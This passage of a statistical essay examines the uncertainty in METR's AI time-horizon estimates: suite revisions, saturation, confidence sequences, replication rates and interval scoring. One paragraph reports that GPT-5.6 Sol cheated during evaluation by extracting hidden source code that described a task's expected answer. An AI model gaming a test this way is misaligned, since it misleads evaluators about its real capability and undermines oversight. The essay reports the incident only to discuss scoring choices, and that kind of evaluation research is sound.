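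METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed when METR enlarged its task suite. The new suite, TH1.1, has 34% more tasks than TH1, but the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The interval's upper limit fell from more than 20 hours to about 12, or from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. (METR's publications put the TH1 upper limit at between 1,225 and 1,285 minutes, probably because each bootstrap uses new random draws.) When METR first published the model's horizon, it thought the original upper limit was likely noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

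The gain was much smaller for other models, as METR's figures in minutes show:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5, then 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1, then 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4, then 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4, then 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0, then 4.7 |

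A task is most informative about a model's horizon when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. In a logistic fit with a known slope, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. For a model with a five-hour horizon and a slope (β) of 0.6, a 20-hour task provides 71% as much information as a five-hour task, a 30-minute task 42%, and a one-minute task 3%. Hundreds of extra short tasks would therefore have done little to narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

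If the interval's width depended only on the number of long tasks, the increase from 14 to 31 would have shrunk it to √(14/31), or 67%, of its old width on a log scale. The part below the estimate shrank to 65%, close to that prediction, and the part above it shrank to 56%. The larger reduction above the estimate makes sense, because the shortage of long tasks had widened that side the most.

The new interval overstates how much METR learned about the model. Only five of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, one fewer than in TH1. The rest have estimated times. The published interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40%, but the total uncertainty fell by only about 12% if we combine the sampling error with ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a shared error in human times. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the narrower interval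 describes a slightly different quantity.

### Better models can widen the interval

On the same 228 tasks, METR's interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a 13-fold range, compared with a fourfold one for its predecessor. Lee explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which he recalled as 14 and a half hours, to 8 or 20. (METR's corrected figure is 12.)

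This saturation came quickly. METR released TH1.1 at the end of January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The Mythos interval covers a factor of 6.5, half the factor for Opus 4.6, even though the suite measures Mythos less well. Both upper limits lie beyond the longest task, which takes about 30 hours, so they depend on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. The width of an interval is therefore a poor test of saturation, and it is better to check whether the model fails enough of the longest tasks.

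### When the data support only a lower bound

Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks are independent, each takes a person 20 hours, and a model solves all ten. A model with a 50% success rate at that length would solve all ten about once in 1,000 attempts at the set. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 74%, so the 50% horizon is longer than 20 hours, as long as success doesn't become more likely on longer tasks.

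These results put no upper limit on the horizon. With METR's curve and a slope (β) of 0.6, the chance of ten successes is about 1% if the horizon is 40 hours, 7% if it is 80 hours and 42% if it is 320 hours. The chance keeps rising towards 100%, so ten successes are never evidence against a longer horizon. The curve can also raise the lower bound, but the amount depends on the slope. A success rate of 74% at 20 hours implies a horizon of 67 hours if β is 0.6 and 41 hours if β is 1, but if the slope is unknown, it implies only that the horizon is more than 20 hours.

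To support an upper limit, a suite needs tasks of some length at which the model succeeds clearly less than half the time. This requires at least five independent tasks of that length, all failed, because a model with an even chance on each would fail all five about 3% of the time. Repeated runs of one task can't replace independent tasks. If a model fails a single 100-hour task thirty times, that task is too hard for it, but it might find another 100-hour task easy. Without failures on enough independent tasks, the evaluator should publish a lower bound and leave the upper end open.

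A Bayesian interval will still have an upper limit here, but the limit comes from the prior. Publishing a forecast is fine as long as readers can tell it from a measurement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guesses that by the end of 2026 AI agents will have horizons of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, and doubts that the evaluation team will be able to build similar tasks to measure this. A report could print that guess beside "at least 16 hours", with the author's reasons.

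Some critics think the alarm about saturation is overdone. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite is exhausted only at 50% success and has plenty of room left at 80%. He is right that there is room at 80%, because the 80% horizon for Mythos is about four hours and the suite has tasks well above and well below that length. But this figure doesn't determine the 50% horizon, which would be 13 hours if β is 0.8 and 44 hours if β is 0.4. The 80% horizon is therefore useful to someone who needs reliable work from the model, as long as they allow for the choice of curve, but it is little help to a safety team that wants to know the longest tasks the model might manage.

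Sometimes even the lower bound depends on a scoring decision. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR gave three time horizons for the model, which differ in how they treat cheating. More runs would make each horizon more precise but wouldn't show which one to use. The lowest is 11.3 hours and counts cheating as failure. It is the natural starting point for a lower bound, but the bound has to be below 11.3 hours to allow for sampling error.

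### TH2 and the price of an upper limit

Kinniment and colleagues responded to saturation by using the much longer tasks in TH2. According to Newsroom America, they found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

For a saturated model, adding longer tasks should first change the upper end of the interval. If the model fails enough of them, the interval gains an upper bound. If it solves them, the lower bound rises and the upper end stays open. The central estimate can move either way, because measured results replace an extrapolation. Kinniment and colleagues still say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so TH2 should not be taken as a permanent fix.

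Part of the difficulty is cost. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so the five failed tasks that an upper limit requires would cost at least $160,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers willing to spend a month on a single task.

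Estimating how long a task takes a human is much cheaper than timing people, but less accurate. According to the noise figures METR used for its SIMEX correction, a researcher's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, while the average of four successful attempts is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a suite's longest tasks have only estimated times, it can still show that a model fails them, but their position on the time scale is much less certain. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel, but consistently overestimating long projects would move the upper limit for every strong model.

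Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking horizons against diagnostic plots when a suite grows to include longer tasks. One of these plots shows each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes a person. If the plot is flat across the new tasks, so that 200-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, a small gain in ability would multiply the horizon several times over. The interval would then stay wide however many tasks METR added in that range. The flat stretch they found on TH1.1 ends at 30 minutes, so it no longer matters much for the strongest models.

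### Stopping when the interval looks good

When new data arrive in batches, checking the interval after each batch and stopping once it looks convincing lowers the coverage. If an evaluator calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true success rate. A developer that keeps testing until the interval clears a safety threshold will therefore get a false pass more often than the stated 5% suggests.

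Stopping once the interval is narrow enough also causes problems, especially with few sources, because they sometimes agree closely by luck. Suppose an evaluator sets a target width that three sources can meet only if their observed spread is less than half the real spread. They meet it about 22% of the time, and when they do, the Hartung–Knapp interval contains the true average only 78% of the time.

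A confidence sequence solves the problem of repeated looks at one growing test. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of tasks, constructed so that there is at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. The evaluator can then look after every task and stop for any reason. For pass-or-fail tasks drawn independently from one pool, a simple version is

score ± 0.5 × √[(n + m) × log((n + m)/(0.0025m))] / n.

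Here n is the number of tasks so far, 0.5 is the largest standard deviation a pass-or-fail result can have, and 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate. The constant m determines where the sequence is tightest, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing any results. About an eighth of the planned number of tasks is a good choice. With m set to 25, the sequence compares with the ordinary interval as follows:

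| Tasks so far | Ordinary 95% interval at a score of 50% | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±15.4 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±10.7 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±7.7 points |
| 800 | ±3.5 points | ±5.5 points |

An interval that allows the evaluator to stop at any time is more than 50% wider than an ordinary 95% interval, so it needs roughly two and a half times as many tasks for the same precision. An evaluator who plans only four looks can get a narrower interval by using an ordinary 98.75% interval at each look, which has a multiplier of 2.5 and gives ±12.5 points at 100 tasks.

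If the prior fairly describes what the analyst believed, a Bayesian credible interval doesn't depend on why testing stopped, because the same results lead to the same updated belief. But many readers take a published 95% interval to mean that 95% of such intervals contain the true value, which can be badly wrong when the analyst checks the results repeatedly during testing and the prior is poor.

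Confidence sequences let an evaluator choose when to stop, but not change the pool of tasks. If the evaluator adds harder tasks because the model solved the old ones, the success rate being estimated changes, and the earlier guarantee no longer applies. Confidence sequences also don't correct for selective publication. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It has not published one for every notable model, which it attributes to limited capacity. If a very wide interval also makes an estimate harder to stand behind, the published intervals will be narrower on average than those for all notable models.

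### Rules for revising a published interval

An interval can change because of new data, new tasks, a repaired program or a better model, and readers can't tell which from the new numbers alone. The following rules would let them find out.

1. **Give each task set a version.** Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from the first suite, so METR rightly shows TH1 and TH1.1 as separate series.
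2. **Re-estimate older models on the new version.** From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on TH1 and 61-fold on TH1.1. Someone who took GPT-4's horizon from TH1 and GPT-5's from TH1.1 would get 40-fold, which is wrong for both suites.
3. **Test models before they disappear.** METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It managed to run two of them on the new tasks in its old harness before their developer withdrew them. For a model that has already gone, an evaluator can compare it with newer ones on the unchanged tasks only, and accept a wider interval.
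4. **Record why the width changed.** METR's update log has an entry for 3 March 2026 that mentions a corrected regularization mistake, but the entry doesn't give the effect on the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, a useful entry would read: "110–1,268 minutes became 170–729. Long tasks rose from 14 to 31, of which 5 have measured human times. The harness also changed." Where several things changed at once, the evaluator should recalculate the interval after each change, using the old runs where possible.
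5. **Keep the old intervals public.** The entry should include the date, the version and the program that produced each one, so that anyone can later compare them with new results.

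## Whether new results should fall inside earlier intervals

The chance that a new result falls inside an earlier interval depends on how the two measurements are related. Readers will check new results against any old intervals an evaluator keeps public, and they may be wrong to take a result inside the interval as confirmation or one outside it as evidence of a mistake.

### Why a 95% interval contains 83% of repeats

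Suppose an evaluator measures the same capability twice, with fresh tasks each time, and both estimates have a standard error of s. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The second estimate falls inside the first one's 95% interval if the two differ by less than 1.96s. That happens with probability

P(|Z| < 1.96/√2) = P(|Z| < 1.39) = 83%,

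where Z follows the standard normal distribution.

Many researchers expect a 95% interval to contain 95% of repeat results. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) describes an online study in which authors from leading journals in psychology, neuroscience and medicine marked where ten repeats of an experiment might plausibly fall. Most of them seemed to hold this belief, so they expected fewer than a third as many repeats to fall outside the interval as chance alone produces.

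The 83% is an average over many first estimates. If the first estimate equals the true value, its interval contains 95% of repeats. If the estimate is off by one standard error, the interval contains 83%, and if it is off by two, 48%. Several new results may therefore all fall outside the same earlier interval just because the first estimate happened to be far from the true value.

How often a new result falls inside the earlier interval also depends on the new test's precision. A new test with four times as many tasks as the old one has half the standard error, and its result falls inside the interval 92% of the time. With a quarter as many tasks, the result falls inside only 62% of the time.

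If the two tests share tasks, their errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference, as they do for two models tested on the same tasks. For equally precise estimates with correlation ρ, the limit of 1.39 becomes 1.96/√(2(1 − ρ)):

| Correlation between the two errors | Limit | Chance of landing inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 3.10 | 99.8% |

If two suites of n₁ and n₂ tasks have c tasks in common, the correlation between their plain averages is about c/√(n₁n₂). For two 200-task suites that share 100 tasks, the correlation is about 0.5. It is a little lower when the evaluator reruns the shared tasks, because the random variation between runs is independent.

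### When the target quantity changes

All these percentages rest on the assumption that both tests have the same true value. Cumming states this assumption and adds that real repeats, with different people and slightly different procedures, will vary more.

If the true values differ by one standard error, an independent and equally precise second estimate falls inside the first estimate's 95% interval 73% of the time. This drops to 49% at two standard errors and 23% at three. When the true values differ, more data makes misses more frequent. Suppose a model's horizon is 1.5 times as long on one suite as on another, and each estimate has a standard error of a factor of 1.4. The second estimate falls inside the first interval 69% of the time. With four times as many tasks in each suite, it does so only 37% of the time, even though both estimates are more precise.

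In the earlier example of three sources that disagreed by more than chance would explain, the true horizons on different suites typically varied by a factor of 2.3. An estimate from a fourth suite would fall inside any one source's 95% interval only about a third of the time. The prediction interval allows for that variation, so it is the right one to compare with a result from another source.

Some recent disagreements don't test an earlier interval. METR's intervals never covered OpenAI's internal work, so the slower growth Naam reports in that work isn't evidence that the intervals were too narrow. A TH2 horizon outside a model's TH1.1 interval would be only weak evidence that the interval was too narrow, because the mix of tasks has changed.

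### Seven models on two suites

When METR updated its suite from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, for example, it said that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Its table gives the old and new estimates for seven models. The last column below shows how far each new estimate moved towards the nearer limit of the old interval, on a log scale.

| Model | TH1 horizon and interval (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon | Share of the distance to the limit |
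|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | 62% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 | 13% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | 114% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | 56% |

Six of the seven new results fall inside the earlier intervals. About one miss in seven would be normal for independent, equally precise suites, but these suites were far from independent because TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks. The correlation is about 0.8 if all 155 count as shared and 0.5 if only the 102 unchanged ones do. These figures are rough because a horizon depends mostly on tasks near the model's limit.

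At those correlations, and allowing for the larger size of the new suite, a new estimate should fall inside the old interval about 97% to 99.8% of the time. The expected number of misses among seven models is between 0.01 and 0.24. Six hits are weak reassurance because they would have been likely in almost any case. For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a real shift of one standard error would still leave the new estimate inside the old interval 94% of the time.

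The sizes of the changes contain more information than the count. The typical change (root mean square) was 1.1 times the model's old standard error, compared with the 0.6 to 0.9 expected given the overlap. Most of the excess comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and without it the typical change is 0.8. Results from seven models tested on the same tasks aren't enough to determine whether something other than sampling error contributed.

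However, the horizons fell for both versions of GPT-4 and rose for all five newer models, which fits METR's view that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty. The harness can't fully explain the changes, because when METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in its old harness on both suites, the horizon still fell by 35%.

The single miss also lies on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where METR's intervals are probably too narrow.

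The comparison was closer for the growth rate. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time was 165 days on TH1, with a 95% interval from 129 to 211. On TH1.1 it was 131 days, inside the old interval by about two days. METR warned readers not to be reassured by this, because the old interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas the two suites overlap substantially.

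The forum post *METR Time Horizons* presents faster progress as the most relevant news from the update. Its headline rate of tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 110 days, but the old suite had already given 109 days for models released since 2024. Most of the difference from METR's older figure of seven months therefore comes from looking at a later period.

### Testing the difference

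It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two results and see whether it contains zero. As in a paired comparison of two models, the standard error of the difference between results with standard errors s₁ and s₂ is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, which gives a 95% interval from 40% to 60%. The evaluator then adds 100 new tasks, and the score on all 200 is 58%, which is inside the old interval. But the model must have solved 66 of the added tasks, 16 more than of the original ones, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The added tasks are probably easier, which the evaluator could not tell from the old interval.

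If the new suite contains every task in the old one, the change in a plain average equals the gap between the averages of the added and old tasks, multiplied by the added tasks' share of the new suite. Comparing those two groups directly uses independent data and needs no estimate of ρ.

The published intervals for the doubling time are enough for a rough version of the test. The calculation below assumes the errors are normal on a log scale and uses three guesses for the correlation.

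| Assumed correlation | 95% interval for new ÷ old doubling time | Chance of a change this large from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 to 1.09 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.99 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.2% |

A result inside the old interval may still be a statistically significant change, and one outside it can be due to chance. GPT-4's estimate fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, which is outside the old interval, but the new estimate has a wide interval too, from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. If the suites are independent, chance would produce a change that large about 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2%, before allowing for GPT-4 being the most extreme of seven models.

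For horizons, an analyst can replace the guesses with the joint bootstrap described for comparing two models. Here, each round draws one sample of task families from both suites and fits each suite's horizon to that suite's results for those families. METR has put the data for both suites in a public repository, so outsiders could do this too.

A significant difference means that the two sets of tasks give different answers, not that either suite is wrong, and readers should not treat one as a more precise version of the other. Switching suites shortened the doubling time by 21%, while none of ErnestScribbler's changes to the handling of human times moved it by as much as 10%. The choice of tasks seems to matter more than errors in timing them, at least for the growth rate.

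Anthropic's own estimate of its acceleration, a ratio of 1.7, lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the two estimates presumably share much of their data, apart from the unreleased models that METR added. Their agreement shows that the added models didn't change the ratio much, but it is little evidence of what an independent measurement would show.

### The record in physics

Physicists have published values with error bars for long enough to check how often later results fall inside them. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that the reported uncertainties consistently underestimated the actual errors. In one set of 306 particle properties, 7% of the later values lay outside limits that should have excluded 2%.

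In *Not Normal* (2016), Bailey examined about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²). If all the error bars were right and the errors normally distributed, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two combined standard errors.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard errors | By more than 5 | Multiplier that covers 95% of pairs |
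|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

By interpolation between Bailey's figures, the second of two equally precise measurements would fall inside the first one's 95% interval about 70% of the time in medicine, particle physics and nuclear physics, and about half the time in the comparisons between laboratories. Both rates are below the 83%. Bailey's formula leaves out covariance, but accounting for positive correlations would make the record look worse, because they shrink the difference that chance should produce.

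The Particle Data Group is less worried about its own field. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes the group's comment that its plots of past values mostly show a "dull progression toward greater precision", consistent with the earliest points. The post disagrees, citing Henrion and Fischhoff. Bailey's data give some support to both positions. For the properties of stable particles, which are easier to study, only 9% of pairs differ by more than two standard errors. That rate is much lower than in most of Bailey's other groups, but still twice what a normal distribution predicts.

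Recommended values should be steadier than single measurements. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, explains that each official adjustment of the physical constants gathers the best measurements available. Successive adjustments therefore share data, much as TH1 and TH1.1 share tasks, so a new value should usually stay well inside the old limits. Some new values have nevertheless fallen outside them, as the gravitational constant's did after 1987.

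Good calibration is possible. When six experienced national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, their disagreements were close to normally distributed, but large disagreements were common when they measured things like mercury in salmon. AI testing seems closer to the second case because the tasks, harnesses and models all change within months. I expect fewer than 83% of independent repeats to land inside published AI intervals, but nobody has enough repeats to estimate how many fewer.

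### The pressure to agree

It is fair to judge an evaluator over the long run by whether new results fall inside its earlier error bars, because error bars that results keep falling outside are arguably unusable. Applying this standard to a single result before publication is harmful, because the easiest way to meet it is to adjust the result.

If an evaluator publishes any new result that lands inside the old interval, but repeats the test with fresh tasks whenever one lands outside and publishes the repeat, the share of published results inside the old interval rises from 83% to 95%. Readers wrongly expected 95% even without this policy. Nobody has cheated, and each test is sound, but the policy is harmful when the old estimate was bad. If the estimate was off by two standard errors, a fresh test should land inside the interval 48% of the time, but 73% of published results do, so the error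 takes longer to correct.

Physics has some signs that new results are drawn toward earlier ones. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the modern one. In Bailey's data, physics measurements agree better when they were published close together in time. He takes this as evidence of bias from expectations or from shared methods, though the dates alone aren't enough to tell which. Medical trials show no such pattern. He also notes that researchers, editors and referees examine surprising results especially hard. This extra effort can be worthwhile, since early claims of faster-than-light neutrinos failed that examination.

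Checking only surprising results can leave errors undetected. METR published a correction for a faulty regularization penalty even though its effect was small compared with the published intervals. Investigating only results outside earlier bounds would probably never have revealed the error.

An evaluator can reduce the pressure to match earlier results by choosing its checks before seeing the new result and applying them to every model, whichever way the estimate moved. It can also write down a prediction interval in advance. If possible, the people who decide which runs to exclude should not know how each exclusion changes the horizon. The secret number served the same purpose when the NIST team remeasured the gravitational constant.

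### What to do with a result outside

When a new result falls outside an earlier interval, the order of the checks matters, because each check rules out an explanation that would make the next check misleading.

1. **Check for error.** Rerun the old analysis program on the old data to make sure it reproduces the published figure, then run the same program on the new data. Confirm the model version and read a sample of the transcripts, including successes and failures. Do the same for a few results that landed inside.
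2. **Check the target quantity.** List what changed between the tests. For GPT-4's November 2023 version, METR replaced the harness, revised 53 tasks and added 73. Recalculating the horizon on the 102 unchanged tasks would show how much of the fall the revised and added ones account for. If the target has changed, publish the new figure as a separate series and leave the old interval alone.
3. **Test the difference.** Calculate its interval with the shared tasks taken into account. If the interval contains zero, sampling error is a sufficient explanation, and the evaluator can combine the two results or keep the more precise one.
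4. **Revise the width.** If the difference is still significant and the target is the same, the old interval left out a source of error. The evaluator should enlarge its intervals for other models as well, because they probably left it out too.

All the models that took both tests are a better guide to how much to widen the interval than a single surprising result. Across the seven models above, the typical change from TH1 to TH1.1 was a factor of 1.5. If the next revision of the suite were similar in scale, a 95% range for the revised horizon would extend by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. A suite with entirely new tasks, or with a different mix of tasks, as in TH2, could change the estimates more. The TH2 report by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix of diagnostics for its time horizons, which is worth checking before comparing the two suites.

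Widening the interval is the right response only for the last of these steps. An evaluator who widens it after every miss will hide scoring errors and changes in the target, and will end up with intervals so wide that they contain almost any result.

### Scoring intervals over time

Nobody ever observes a model's true horizon, so a confidence interval can't be marked right or wrong directly. There are two ways around this.

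The first is to follow Bailey and collect standardized differences. For each pair of results, the evaluator divides the difference by its standard error, which should account for the covariance between the two results. If the intervals are the right width, the squares of these standardized differences average about 1, and about 5% of the differences fall below −1.96 or above 1.96. An average square of 4 would mean that the standard errors are typically half as large as they should be.

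The second is to publish forecasts that can be scored against later results, such as a 95% prediction interval for a named model's horizon on the next version of the suite. METR came close in December 2025, when it wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon of more than 20 hours, about the upper limit of its interval. TH1.1 later gave an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours. METR's judgment has held up, but nobody can score it because "surprised" could mean a 2% chance or a 20% chance.

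Counting hits rewards intervals that are too wide, since a range from one second to a century never misses. The interval score also counts width. For a 95% interval, it is

width + 40 × (distance by which the result falls outside),

and lower is better. The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% error rate, and with that value a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the limits they actually believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper, and Nguyen and Fithian used a set of proper rules to compare their curves with METR's.

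Suppose one evaluator allows a factor of 2 on each side of an estimate and another allows a factor of 4, so their intervals are 2 and 4 doublings wide. If the new result is three times the estimate, it falls 0.58 doublings outside the narrower interval, which scores 25. The wider interval contains the result and scores 4, and lower scores are better. The narrower interval has the better average score only if misses like this happen less than about once in 12 results.

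It takes a long time to build a record that shows whether an evaluator's intervals are accurate. With 20 independent forecasts, an evaluator whose 95% intervals are accurate would miss four or more times only about 2% of the time. If the true coverage is 80%, four or more misses happen 59% of the time, so a test that flags four misses would still fail to catch this seriously overconfident evaluator 41% of the time. Models tested on the same suite share its errors, so seven models on TH1.1 provide much less evidence than seven independent forecasts, and METR has revised its suite only twice.

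Splitting the existing data gives a quicker, partial check. An analyst can divide the task families at random into two halves, calculate the interval from one half and see whether it contains the estimate from the other. Over many random splits, about 83% of the intervals should contain the other half's estimate. A lower figure would show that the bootstrap understates how much the estimate depends on which tasks were chosen. The check can't detect errors that both halves share, such as human times that are all too long.

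An evaluator can use its record of past errors to correct new intervals. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed this after measuring the errors in past physical measurements, population projections and US energy projections. He fitted the large errors with an exponential distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. If past errors followed an exponential distribution with a scale of one reported standard error, 5% of them would exceed 3.0 standard errors. An evaluator with that record would need to multiply the width of its usual 95% intervals by about 1.5.
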